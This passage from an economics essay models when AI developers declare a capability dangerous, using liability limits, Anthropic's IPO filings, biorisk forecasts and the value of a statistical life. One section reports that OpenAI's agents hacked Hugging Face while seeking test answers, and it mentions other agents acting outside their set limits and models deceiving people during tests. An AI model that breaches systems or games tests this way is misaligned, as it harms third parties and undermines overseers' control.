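A small b is therefore not enough to reverse the gap. A developer that collects 3% of the benefits (b = 0.03) is still too slow to declare a capability dangerous if it bears only 1% of the harm (a = 0.01). Choosing between the columns requires evidence on how much harm developers actually bear. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, expect companies to invest too little in reducing harm to non-customers and in creating benefits for them. This implies that a and b are both small, which doesn't determine whether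 the developer's cutoff is higher or lower than society's.

An unnecessary designation can never cost more than L, while a missing one can cost almost as much as H. For example, a developer with b at 0.03 and a at 0.1 designates too readily when the probability is between 0.6% and 1.96%. Society's expected loss in that range is at most about $0.7bn, compared with nearly $4.5bn in the original case. Someone who doesn't know whether a developer's cutoff is too low or too high should therefore worry more that it is too high.

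There are also good reasons to doubt that b is as low as 3%. Nordhaus's figure describes the returns to whole technologies over decades, including benefits that arrived after competitors copied them, whereas a designation usually restricts one model for a matter of months. The cost of a designation also includes safeguards, which the developer pays for itself unless it can raise its prices. Suppose safeguards make up 20% of L and the developer bears all of that, plus 3% of the rest. Then b is about 22% and the private cutoff is 4.3%. With a at 10%, the developer is still too slow to make the designation if safeguards make up more than about 7% of L.

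Competition raises b further. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people about giving up every AI tool at once, but their respondents used 2.6 products on average, and using several had no significant effect on how much they valued access. The researchers think this may be because the tools are close substitutes. If so, a user who loses one model will switch to another and lose little, but the developer still loses the customer. Suppose a needless designation costs the developer $600m, costs users $50m and brings rivals $400m in extra profit. Society loses $250m, so b is 600/250, or 2.4. The developer's cutoff is still 10.7%, while society's falls to 0.5%. A lasting advantage for whoever releases first would raise b again, although Askell and colleagues point out that companies sometimes do better by entering a market late.

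Restrictions hurt people more when they have no substitute. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) concludes that a laboratory may prefer either more or less restriction than society does when releasing models useful for both attack and defence. In Commey's illustrative baseline, well-resourced attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find an adequate substitute for a restricted model, while ordinary defenders take 1.43. After one year, half the defenders would still lack one, compared with 39% of the attackers.

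These defenders lose a capability the model really has, so their loss reduces H instead of adding to L. If it lowers H from $50bn to $30bn and the developer's own stake remains $5bn, then a rises from 0.10 to 0.17 and the social cutoff rises to 3.2%. The developer is still too slow, but the gap in odds narrows from a factor of 6 to a factor of 3.6.

Determining whether the developer's cutoff is higher or lower than society's requires measuring the developer's loss and the total loss to everyone from both over-designation and a miss. For over-designation, this means measuring the developer's lost profit and spending on safeguards when it restricts a model, how many of its users move to rivals, and how much worse off those users are afterwards. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' survey could be adapted to ask biologists or security engineers how much money they would accept to give up one model,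 or one kind of answer from it, while keeping all the others. For a miss, it requires estimating the developer's probable losses from lawsuits, departing customers and withdrawn products as a fraction of the total harm that designation would avert. The survey is feasible now, but the losses from a miss are much harder to estimate.

### Developers that care about more than profit

People who run AI companies may care about the victims of an attack even if the company doesn't have to compensate them. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argue that motives other than profit will generally favour responsible development and "rarely push against it". They therefore treat a company that seeks only profit as a worst case, and don't think it plausibly describes actual AI companies.

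Such motives add to a in the formula. Let w be the value the developer puts on a dollar of harm to other people, with w = 0 for a profit-seeker and w = 1 for a perfect altruist. The developer's effective share of H becomes a + w(1 − a). In the running case, a developer that valued a dollar of harm to others at 22 cents would have an effective share of 0.3 and a cutoff of 3.8%. It would therefore designate at a probability of 5%, though a w of 14 cents would be enough for it to do so. To agree with society at every probability, it would need an effective share of 0.6, or a w of about 56 cents.

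This counts only the people whom a missed capability would hurt. An altruist should also care about the patients and engineers who lose a useful model, so b must also rise, to b + w(1 − b). Such impartial altruism moves the developer's cutoff towards society's, whether it starts above or below. In the running case it still favours designation, because most of the losses the developer ignores are harms from a miss. At a probability of 5%, the developer was saving $0.32bn at a cost to others of $1.87bn, so it would switch to designation if it valued each dollar lost by others at a little over 17 cents of its own money.

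Askell and colleagues' claim is less secure when a developer is motivated by a mission. A company that exists to cure diseases or spread the benefits of AI may give more weight to lost benefits than to possible harm. If its enthusiasm raises b from 0.6 to 0.9 and a stays the same, its cutoff rises from 10.7% to 15.3%, and the profit-seeking developer is then not the worst case.

The decision-makers' own survival also adds to a, since a large enough disaster would kill them too. Suppose an executive owns 1% of the company. An over-designation costs her $6m and a miss costs her $50m, so her cutoff is 10.7%, the same as the company's. If a miss would also expose her to a 1% chance of death, and she would pay $10m to avoid that risk, her cutoff falls only to 9.1%. If the chance of death is 10% and she would pay $100m, it falls to 3.8%. Fear for one's own life can therefore restrain a developer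 considerably, but only where the capability could plausibly kill people far from the original attack.

A race between developers may remove even this restraint. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players competing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. A catastrophe would ruin both players, whichever one caused it. A player that waits gives up the prize and is still exposed to its rival's mistake. The loss from a catastrophe is therefore the same whether a player goes first or second, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Players will deploy even when they expect to lose by it, and a worse catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which they do. Even a player that fully counts its own ruin deploys too early, because the two players' combined loss is twice its own.

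The cancellation depends on the strong assumptions that the winner takes nearly everything and that the rival is about to deploy something just as dangerous. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players choose before the race begins and mutual restraint can be stable if the danger exceeds the advantage of going first. Most designations today concern a single model and a narrower threat, so the cancellation should usually be partial. If there were an 80% chance that a rival's model would expose the executive to the same danger anyway, designation would remove only a fifth of her 10% risk of death. She might pay $20m for that instead of $100m, and her cutoff would be 7.9%. Society's cutoff would also rise, because designation would avert less harm, but the developer would still lose its customers to the rival.

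## How much of the harm and the loss developers bear

The shares used so far, 10% of the harm of a miss and 60% of the loss from over-designation, were assumptions. Evidence on the real shares is scarce, partly because AI companies long kept their accounts private. Anthropic published its accounts on 26 October 2026, when it applied to sell stock to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and the amendments of 2 and 10 November make it possible to estimate how much one developer could pay after a disaster and how much it would lose by holding a model back.

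### The limit on what a company can pay

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell studied people and companies that cannot pay for all the harm they may cause. A company with $150bn in assets that causes $1tn of harm can lose only $150bn, so the other $850bn adds nothing to its private cost. If the law makes such a company pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was, the company will take too little care and engage too often in dangerous activities. It also has less reason to buy insurance, since part of the premium would cover damages it could never have paid itself. A negligence rule, under which a careful company owes nothing, can work better, because a company may take the required care to protect its assets.

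The $150bn figure is roughly what Anthropic could raise without selling its business. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports $95.6bn in cash and $36.3bn in short-term investments on 30 September. The company expected another $79.4bn from its share sale in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and suppliers and other large investors were buying a further $26bn of shares privately. These amounts total about $237bn. However, Anthropic must pay $69.8bn within a year under existing contracts, mostly for computing, and in a bankruptcy the suppliers under those contracts would compete with the victims for its money. Subtracting the $69.8bn leaves $167bn, which I round down to $150bn to allow for other debts.

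The table shows how a $150bn cap on damages would affect the developer's share of the harm, a. It assumes that the harm is certain if the developer misses the capability, and that damages are the developer's only cost from a miss. As before, L is $1bn and b is 0.6.

| Harm of a miss | a if courts always make the developer pay | a if they do so one time in five | Developer's cutoff at one time in five | Social cutoff |
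|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | 100% | 20% | 75% | 50% |
| $10bn | 100% | 20% | 23% | 9.1% |
| $100bn | 100% | 20% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| $1tn | 15% | 3% | 1.96% | 0.1% |
| $10tn | 1.5% | 0.3% | 1.96% | 0.01% |

The developer's share of the harm, a, is constant for harms up to $150bn. Above that, a falls in inverse proportion to the harm, so the developer's cutoff stays at 1.96% while society's keeps falling. For a harm of $10tn, the developer requires odds 200 times as high as society does before declaring the capability dangerous.

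The limit can also matter when H is only $50bn, because H is an average over what might happen. If a miss were certain to cause $50bn of harm, a developer that always had to pay damages could pay in full, and its cutoff would be 1.2%. If a miss instead had a 10% chance of causing $500bn of harm, the developer would expect to pay only $15bn, and its cutoff would be 3.8%. With a 1% chance of $5tn, it would expect to pay $1.5bn, and its cutoff would be 29%. Society's cutoff is 1.96% in all three cases, so damages restrain a developer least when the danger is a rare and enormous disaster.

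Anthropic is worth far more than $150bn, but it could not raise its full market value to pay damages. At the offer price of $83 a share, its outstanding shares are worth about $1.1tn (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). It could sell new shares, and in a bankruptcy its creditors could take over the business, but investors would pay much less for shares in a company facing claims of that size. Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895.4bn (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). If it lost its customers, it might be unable to meet those commitments, let alone compensate victims.

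### Whether victims would collect

AI companies sometimes pay large sums to people they have wronged. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn to settle a suit over books it allegedly used to train its models. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead* (2026) reports that Anthropic still owed $1.2bn at the end of June. The whole settlement equals about eight days of the company's third-quarter revenue. Several other copyright suits are pending, and Anthropic gives no total for what it might owe.

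Victims of an attack would have a harder case than the authors, who could point to particular books. The victims would have to show that a particular model made the attack possible, even though a criminal chose to carry it out and might have managed with another model. A coalition of advocacy groups is already suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). If the coalition wins, developers will have more reason to expect to pay after a disaster. For now, the one-in-five chance in the table is a guess.

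Insurance could pay victims more than the developer owns, but Anthropic doubts that it can buy enough. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the company's warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* (2026) reports its warning that it may be unable to insure some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. Companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from later suits by investors, so the warnings are weak evidence of how probable a disaster is. The claim about insurance is more informative because outsiders can check what insurers offer.

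### Customers and governments

Damages are only one of the costs a developer might face. In 2019, Askell and colleagues argued that the pressures on companies to behave responsibly are likely to be weaker in AI than in other industries. Customers, courts and regulators can punish a company that sells dangerous products. But customers may be unable to tell how safe an AI system is, and regulators may lack the knowledge to keep up with the technology.

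Anthropic told investors that building trustworthy systems is a collective responsibility and that "the market will reward it", but it also called the returns on its safety spending unclear, according to Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*.

Anthropic's customers have some power over it. More than 1,900 of them each brought in over $1m in a year (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026), and a buyer of that size can test a model before relying on it. Two customers without long-term contracts provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025 (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026). But customers mainly want to protect themselves. A bank would probably leave a developer whose model exposed the bank's accounts, but it has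 less reason to leave one whose model helped somebody start an epidemic abroad.

Customers also want new models. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. Delaying a model therefore quickly loses a developer sales, while missing a dangerous capability loses it customers only if the capability causes harm and people trace that harm to its model.

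If they do trace it, the loss could be very large. If investors concluded that a disaster would lose Anthropic enough customers to reduce its value by 20%, its owners would lose $220bn, more than the company could pay in damages from its available cash. Society would lose less than that because some of those customers would go to rivals, but the full $220bn would still be a private cost to the developer. Fear of losing customers may therefore restrain a company this valuable more than fear of lawsuits.

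Small incidents do not seem to have frightened investors much. Investors bought Anthropic's shares above the price range the company first proposed, after months of reports that AI models had hacked companies and deceived people during tests. Those incidents did far less damage than a disaster causing mass deaths would, so they are weak evidence of how investors would respond to one.

Governments could respond to a disaster by banning a developer's models, but the US government has already punished Anthropic for being too restrictive. In February, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*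 that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and the company has asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic warns that the dispute may lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. Refusing certain uses is different from declaring a capability dangerous, but a developer that expects officials to punish restrictions will count the punishment as a loss from either one, which raises b.

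### Owners, directors and staff

Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, and they can avoid that loss by selling in time. Anthropic's founders and largest shareholders agreed not to sell most of their shares for up to a year after the listing. If a missed capability causes harm three years later, whoever owns the shares then bears the loss. The people who made the decision will bear it only if they kept their shares, or if they sold them for less because buyers foresaw the danger.

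Developers' staff could also be among the victims, but they are few. According to thezvi's commentary on the filing, Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, less than one in a million of the world's population. If an epidemic struck people at random, their deaths would add almost nothing to a, although individual executives may care a great deal about their own survival.

The directors may also give weight to outsiders. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of benefiting humanity. The law does not specify how much weight to give each, and in Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty. After the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its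 systems are safe. But the company decides when it is confident enough, and it admits that it may misjudge which capabilities to restrict.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI said that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI models, while looking for answers to a test. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* lists this among several cases since July in which agents acted outside the limits that developers had set. The breach harmed a third party while the model was still being tested.

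OpenAI's documented losses are mostly time and computing. According to its *Path to Astra*, it paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and Constantin estimates that new monitoring requires 20% extra computing. Hugging Face presumably had to do the usual work after an intrusion, such as investigating what the agents had reached, repairing systems and reassuring users. Without a dollar figure for what that work cost, we can't use the breach to estimate a.

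The incident illustrates why *a* can differ from the fraction of the harm that a developer compensates. A training pause costs the developer money but pays the victim nothing. If OpenAI lost more from the pause than everyone else lost from the breach, *a* was above 1. That is possible for a small incident that attracts a lot of attention, even though *a* would be tiny for a catastrophe. A developer could learn from such incidents to fear embarrassment and still have too little incentive to avoid risking a catastrophe.

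### What a delay costs the developer

OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. The model had done badly in safety evaluations, so this was probably not an over-designation. But a delay loses a developer about the same sales whether or not the danger is real, so such cases can still help estimate b.

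The cancellation is documented, but its cost has to be inferred. Anthropic's revenue gives an idea of the scale. At the end of October, it was running at about $81bn a year, $10bn more than a month earlier, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica*, so monthly revenue had grown by about $0.8bn. If holding back a new model stopped that growth for a month, and sales caught up as soon as the model came out, the company would lose about $0.8bn in revenue.

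It would save some of that by renting less computing at short notice, on which it spent $5bn in the third quarter, but it would still have to pay for most of its long-term contracts. The developer's $0.6bn loss in the running case is therefore plausible for a one-month delay. A three-month delay would cost about $5bn in revenue, because the shortfall would grow from $0.8bn in the first month to $2.5bn in the third. These estimates are too high if existing models would have kept attracting customers, and too low if some customers would have left for good.

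The cost of the two-week training pause is harder to estimate. The pause may have delayed later models, but OpenAI could have used some of the idle computers to serve customers, so it may have lost much less than it would from two weeks without a new product.

The value of b also depends on how easily users can switch to another model. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models are about four months behind the best closed ones. Users who need a model for ordinary programming therefore lose little if one new model is late, so b may be close to 1 or even higher in that case.

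OpenAI limited only Astra's cyber features and can still sell the rest of the model to everyone, so it probably loses a small part of its sales. Security teams without access to the restricted features may have no equally good substitute, so their loss could be large compared with OpenAI's. In that case, b would be much lower than for a delay of the whole model. This is an inference from who can use the features, since neither loss has a documented value.

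### Plausible ranges

For a company of Anthropic's size, a range of about 0.04 to 0.3 for a is defensible in the running case. Suppose a miss brings a 10% chance of a $500bn disaster, so H is $50bn. At the low end, if the disaster happens, the company has a 5% chance of paying $150bn in damages and a 10% chance of losing a tenth of its $1.1tn value for other reasons. Its expected loss is $18.5bn for each disaster, or $1.85bn for each miss, which is about 4% of H. At the high end, it has a 20% chance of paying the damages and a 50% chance of losing a fifth of its value. Its expected loss for each miss is then $14bn, or 28% of H.

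The range is lower for larger disasters and smaller companies. Shareholders with $1.1tn at stake can bear at most 11% of a $10tn loss, even if they are certain to lose everything. The owners of a start-up worth $5bn can bear at most 1% of a $500bn loss.

A reasonable range for b is 0.2 to 1, though it could be higher where a rival sells a close substitute. The low end fits a restriction that deprives users of something they cannot easily replace, while the developer pays mainly for safeguards. With H at $50bn and L at $1bn, the ranges for a and b put the developer's cutoff between 1.3% and 33%, compared with society's 1.96%. Most combinations make the developer too slow to designate, but it would be too quick if a were 0.3 and b were 0.2.

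The least certain input to a is how much of its value a developer would lose after a catastrophe that people traced to its model, because no such catastrophe has happened. The least certain input to b is how much users lose when one model is unavailable but the others remain available.

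## Putting a money value on mass-casualty harm

The running case sets the harm of a miss, H, at $50bn. Nobody can observe such a figure, so an analyst has to build it from smaller estimates. Suppose that a dangerous capability raises the yearly chance of a disaster by Δq. The disaster would kill N people, each death has a money value v, and the other damage comes to D. Safeguards avert a fraction f of the expected harm and cost C. For one year of exposure,

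H = f × Δq × (N × v + D) − C

As before, H assumes that the capability is present, so p does not appear in the formula.

### The value of a statistical life

Economists usually take v from the *value of a statistical life* (VSL), the total that a group of people would pay for small risk reductions expected to save one life among them. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $14.2m, and on average one fewer of them would die. The US Department of Transportation's official VSL is currently $14.2m for analyses with a base year of 2025 (*Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*, 2021). The department has raised it from $9.1m in 2012, in line with prices and real incomes.

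*Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks* (Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues, 2010) describes two ways to estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL). Wage studies compare the pay of workers who face different risks of death on the job, controlling for education and other influences on pay. If workers earn $142 a year more for each extra 1 in 100,000 risk of death, their VSL is $14.2m. Surveys ask people what they would pay for something that lowers a risk, such as a medical treatment. Wage studies rely on real choices, but mostly about accidents at work. Surveys can describe the risk that the analyst cares about, but respondents don't have to pay the amount they state.

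Robinson and colleagues list four reviews of the American wage studies, with best estimates ranging from $2.0m to $11.1m in 2008 dollars. They prefer a single study with better data on workplace deaths, which gives $6.5m after adjusting for inflation and income, with a 95% confidence interval of $5.1m to $8.2m.

Despite its name, the value of a statistical life (VSL) is a rate of exchange between money and small risks of death, not a measure of what a life is worth. That rate may not hold when the risk is large or when one event kills a great many people.

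### A worked example with epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, from July 2025, gives estimates of Δq. The institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, for the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

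The capability therefore adds 1.2 percentage points to the annual probability of an epidemic. With 100,000 deaths per epidemic, that is 1,200 expected deaths a year. Valuing each death at $14.2m gives an expected annual loss of $17.0bn. Using $13m, which is close to the official value for 2023, gives $15.6bn.

An epidemic would also do economic damage. Suppose it costs $1tn, not counting the lost earnings of the dead, which the VSL already includes. Each epidemic then does $2.42tn of harm, and the capability adds $29bn of expected harm a year.

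The fraction that safeguards avert is harder to estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute also described a future in which AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert put the risk in that case at 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards hard to bypass and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures remove about 89% of the increase. A developer cannot pass a screening law, but if its own safeguards avert half, they avert $14.5bn a year.

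If designation costs $1bn whether or not the capability is present, as in the earlier example, H is $13.5bn and L is $1bn, so the social cutoff is 1/14.5, or 6.9%. The danger would have to be about three and a half times as large to reach the running case's $50bn at the same cost.

The table changes one input at a time by a factor of ten.

| Input | Central value | Cutoff if ten times smaller | Cutoff if ten times larger |
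|---|---|---|---|
| Added yearly probability | 1.2 points | 69% | 0.7% |
| Deaths per epidemic | 100,000 | 14.6% | 1.1% |
| Value per death | $14.2m | 14.6% | 1.1% |
| Other damage | $1tn | 11.0% | 1.5% |
| Fraction averted | 50% | 69% | 3.4% (at the maximum of 100%) |
| Cost of designation | $1bn | 0.7% | 69% |

The added probability and the fraction averted multiply everything else, so errors in them carry over fully to the cutoff. Setting the value per death too low matters less, because the economic damage still counts. If the added probability and the fraction averted were both ten times smaller, safeguards would cost more than the harm they averted, and society would not want a designation even if the AI certainly had the capability.

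### How far to trust the inputs

The added probability is the least reliable number in the example. Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If the experts were right about how much this would raise the risk, estimates of the danger should have risen about fivefold.

Later in 2025 the institute surveyed 77 other superforecasters and experts, and Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was again 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the two groups of forecasters differed and the second survey also counted outbreaks that did $1tn of damage. Still, the experts in the first survey may have taken a high test score as a sign of broader progress that o3 did not bring.

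The later survey accompanied a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to making a virus. All three core tasks were completed by 5.2% of those with AI models and the internet and 6.6% of those with the internet alone. The difference could easily be due to chance. The median forecaster had expected 27% and 12%, respectively. Among the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, the median estimate of the risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

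The trial used models from mid-2025, which later models have far surpassed. Parry and colleagues therefore also asked about a future trial in which 25% of novices succeed with AI and 5% without it. The median risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. With the other inputs unchanged, that increase of 0.4 percentage points gives a cutoff of 21%.

Individual forecasters disagreed much more than these medians suggest. In the first round of the later survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200, which is far wider than any disagreement about the VSL.

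The worked example assumes 100,000 deaths, the minimum for an epidemic to count, so a higher death toll could instead lower the cutoff. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers AI that enables an additional 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make pathogens as complex as influenza. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The report equates this increase with about 10,000 expected deaths or $120bn of damage a year, which is $12m per death. For half a percentage point to produce 10,000 expected deaths, the average epidemic must kill about 2 million people. Using 2 million deaths instead of 100,000 lowers the cutoff in the worked example from 6.9% to 0.6%.

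The forecasts compare a world where AI has an ability with a world where it does not, but a developer decides about only one model. If attackers can switch to another company's model, f may be nearer 5% than 50%. An f of 5% would by itself raise the cutoff to 69%. A developer could abuse this argument, since every company can point to the others, and if they all do, none of them will add safeguards.

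### Whether people value deaths from terrorism more highly

People dread an engineered epidemic more than an accident at work, cannot control their exposure to it and do not know how likely it is. In work commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, Robinson and colleagues reviewed 15 survey studies to find out whether such features raise the value per death.

Only one of the 15 studies asked about terrorism. Its 1,108 American respondents valued preventing a death from terrorism about as highly as preventing a traffic death, and about twice as highly as preventing a death from a natural disaster. Three other studies looked at uncertainty about the size of a risk and generally found that it raised values by a factor of two or less.

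A few studies found much larger effects. Japanese respondents, for instance, valued preventing a death from a nuclear disaster 60 times as highly as preventing one from ordinary power generation. Robinson and colleagues attributed this to respondents paying little attention to how unlikely the disaster was. Another study, which varied the number of people killed at once, found little evidence that people want to pay more to prevent each death when many die together.

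Robinson and colleagues conclude that the value of a statistical life (VSL) for terrorism might be higher than the ordinary one, "perhaps by a factor of two at most". *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* describes this as a suggestion that deaths from terrorism should count double, a stronger claim than theirs. It favors using the ordinary VSL and adding the economic, social and psychological effects of an attack separately. Robinson and colleagues would also treat general fear separately, because it may not grow in proportion to the number of deaths.

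It seems better to value public fear separately than to raise the value of a statistical life (VSL) to account for it, since an attack that kills ten people can frighten a country as much as one that kills a thousand. The choice has a modest effect on the cutoff. In the worked example, doubling the VSL to $28.4m lowers the cutoff from 6.9% to 4.3%.

### Whether the VSL holds when a large part of the population dies

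Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, raise the more basic problem that the VSL describes small changes in risk. They expect that people would pay much more than the VSL to escape certain death, but people couldn't pay that much, because a typical VSL is already about seven times what a person will consume in her lifetime. Their claim holds better for the compensation people would demand to accept certain death, which may have no limit.

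The same arithmetic gives implausible results for whole populations. Multiplying a value of a statistical life (VSL) of about $9m to $10m by the number of Americans gives roughly $3,000tn, while Martin and Pindyck put the present value of the country's output over the next 40 years at $800tn. Valued this way, an epidemic that killed a fifth of the population would cost 140% of everything that people will ever consume.

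Martin and Pindyck therefore ask what cut in everybody's consumption would reduce welfare as much as the deaths do. Let φ be the fraction of people who die and s the VSL as a multiple of lifetime consumption. Let η measure how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people become richer. The equivalent cut is

1 − [1 + sφ(η − 1)]^(−1/(η − 1))

Each further cut in consumption reduces welfare more than the last, so the equivalent cut is smaller than the number of deaths times the VSL. The table uses their s of 7 and values of η from 2 to 4. The rows for 5% and 10% are their results, and the other two apply their formula.

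| Fraction of the population killed | Deaths times VSL, as a share of lifetime consumption | Equivalent cut in everybody's consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (about 100,000 Americans) | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 7% | 6% to 7% |
| 5% | 35% | 21% to 26% |
| 10% | 70% | 31% to 41% |

For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, multiplying the number of deaths by a value per life is accurate enough. If 5% of the population dies, about the death rate of the 1918 influenza in Europe and the United States, this method overstates the loss by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7, so the true cutoff is higher by up to the same factor. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about the probability, and it affects only the very largest disasters. The model also leaves out people who would never be born, which matters most when a disaster could cause human extinction.

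The money value of preventing mass death is still high. Martin and Pindyck estimate that Americans should be willing to give up around 10% of their consumption every year to remove a 2% yearly chance of a pandemic like that of 1918. With s at 2 or 3, the figure is still 4% to 9%, or $0.5tn to $1.3tn a year in 2018. The entire budget of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that year was about $8bn. The abstract of their 2021 paper in *The Economic Journal* keeps the estimate of 10% or more.

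About 40% of the 10% arises because people also face economic crises. The prospect of being poorer in the future makes a further loss more painful, so an analyst who considers one catastrophe at a time will undervalue preventing it.

### Deaths and dollars in law and company policy

Laws and company policies often define severe harm by either a number of casualties or an amount of damage. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI safety, uses more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1bn of damage. Business Today reports that Anthropic used the same figures in a draft federal bill to define how dangerous a model must be before the government could block it. New York's RAISE Act, in the version the legislature passed in 2025, used 100 people or $1bn. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic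 damage.

Dividing the damage by the casualties gives a rate for each pair. For OpenAI, the table takes $200bn and 2,000 people.

| Definition | Casualties | Damage | Damage per casualty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 50 | $1bn | $20m |
| RAISE Act (2025 version) | 100 | $1bn | $10m |
| OpenAI's framework | thousands | hundreds of billions | about $100m |
| Parry and colleagues' survey | 100,000 | $1tn | $10m |

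Three of the four rates are close to the official VSL, but they are too imprecise to read as prices. OpenAI's rate, for example, is $10m if "thousands" means 10,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means $100bn, but $900m if they mean 1,000 people and $900bn. The two laws and OpenAI's framework also count serious injuries, which people would pay less to avoid than death, so the implied rate per death would be higher than the table suggests.

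Even if the figures in SB 53's definition were exact, they would not set a price on a death, because either condition is enough without the other. An attack that kills 51 people and damages nothing qualifies, while one that kills 49 people and does $990m of damage does not, even though its total harm would be nearly twice as large at $20m per death. A legislator who priced a death at $20m would add the two kinds of harm together and compare the total with a single limit.

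The paired figures are also minimums. They separate severe harms from lesser ones but don't measure how much worse 5 million deaths are than 50, which an analyst needs to know to calculate H.

### Objections to pricing deaths

Some philosophers hold that life and money are *incommensurable*, meaning that they cannot be ranked on a common scale. They point out that a person may judge neither a safer town nor a richer one to be better, and still judge neither better after the richer town gains another $100. If the two towns had been exactly equal in value, the extra $100 would have made the richer one better. On this view, valuing a death at $14.2m is a mistake about what kind of thing a death is, and a better survey would not correct it.

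A related objection is that workers in dangerous jobs accept their risk in return for higher pay, while the victims of an epidemic neither agree to the risk nor receive compensation for it. The right measure may therefore be how much people would demand before letting a company impose the risk, rather than how much they would pay to avoid it. Robinson and colleagues note that economic theory allows for either measure, but that analysts seldom use the amount people would demand because it is hard to estimate.

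The value of a statistical life (VSL) also depends on income. According to a review that Robinson and colleagues cite, it rises by about 0.5% for each 1% rise in income, so a person with a quarter of another's income would have roughly half the VSL. US agencies avoid the injustice of valuing poorer people's lives less by using one value for everyone their rules affect. This is a moral decision to treat people equally, since the studies show that willingness to pay varies, and it becomes harder to apply when the victims live in much poorer countries.

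A sum of money also doesn't show who gains and who dies. A release that is worth $2bn to a company and its customers but causes $1bn worth of deaths among strangers counts as a net gain of $1bn. Koessler and colleagues observe that limits on risk are based mainly on the principle of utility, although fairness and human rights can also shape them. For example, US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals or prisons. An analyst could similarly give more weight to deaths among people who get nothing from the model.

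The usual reply to all these objections is that any cutoff implies some cost ratio, whether or not the developer calculates one. With the other inputs to the worked example fixed, the social cutoff and the value per death determine each other:

| Cutoff | Implied value per death |
|---|---|
| 10% | $6.7m |
| 5% | $23m |
| 2% | $73m |

No positive value per death can justify a cutoff above 16.7% in this example, because the economic damage alone calls for a lower one.

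Defenders of this reply sometimes overstate what it shows. A developer that designates a capability as dangerous at 5% acts as if a death were worth at least $23m, but it may have acted out of respect for people's rights, without putting a money value on lives. Its decisions may also not fit any single ratio. For example, it could designate a biological capability at 5% and a cyber capability only at 30%, even though the expected deaths and costs are the same.

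Spending inconsistently to avert deaths is a problem even for someone who refuses to put a price on them. Suppose a company spends $1bn on safeguards that avert 10 expected deaths and refuses to spend $1bn on others that would avert 100. By moving the money, it could avert 90 more expected deaths at no extra cost. This argument compares only lives with lives, so someone who rejects prices can still demand that a developer use the same ratio of money to expected deaths averted in every case, unless it can give a reason for treating some deaths differently.

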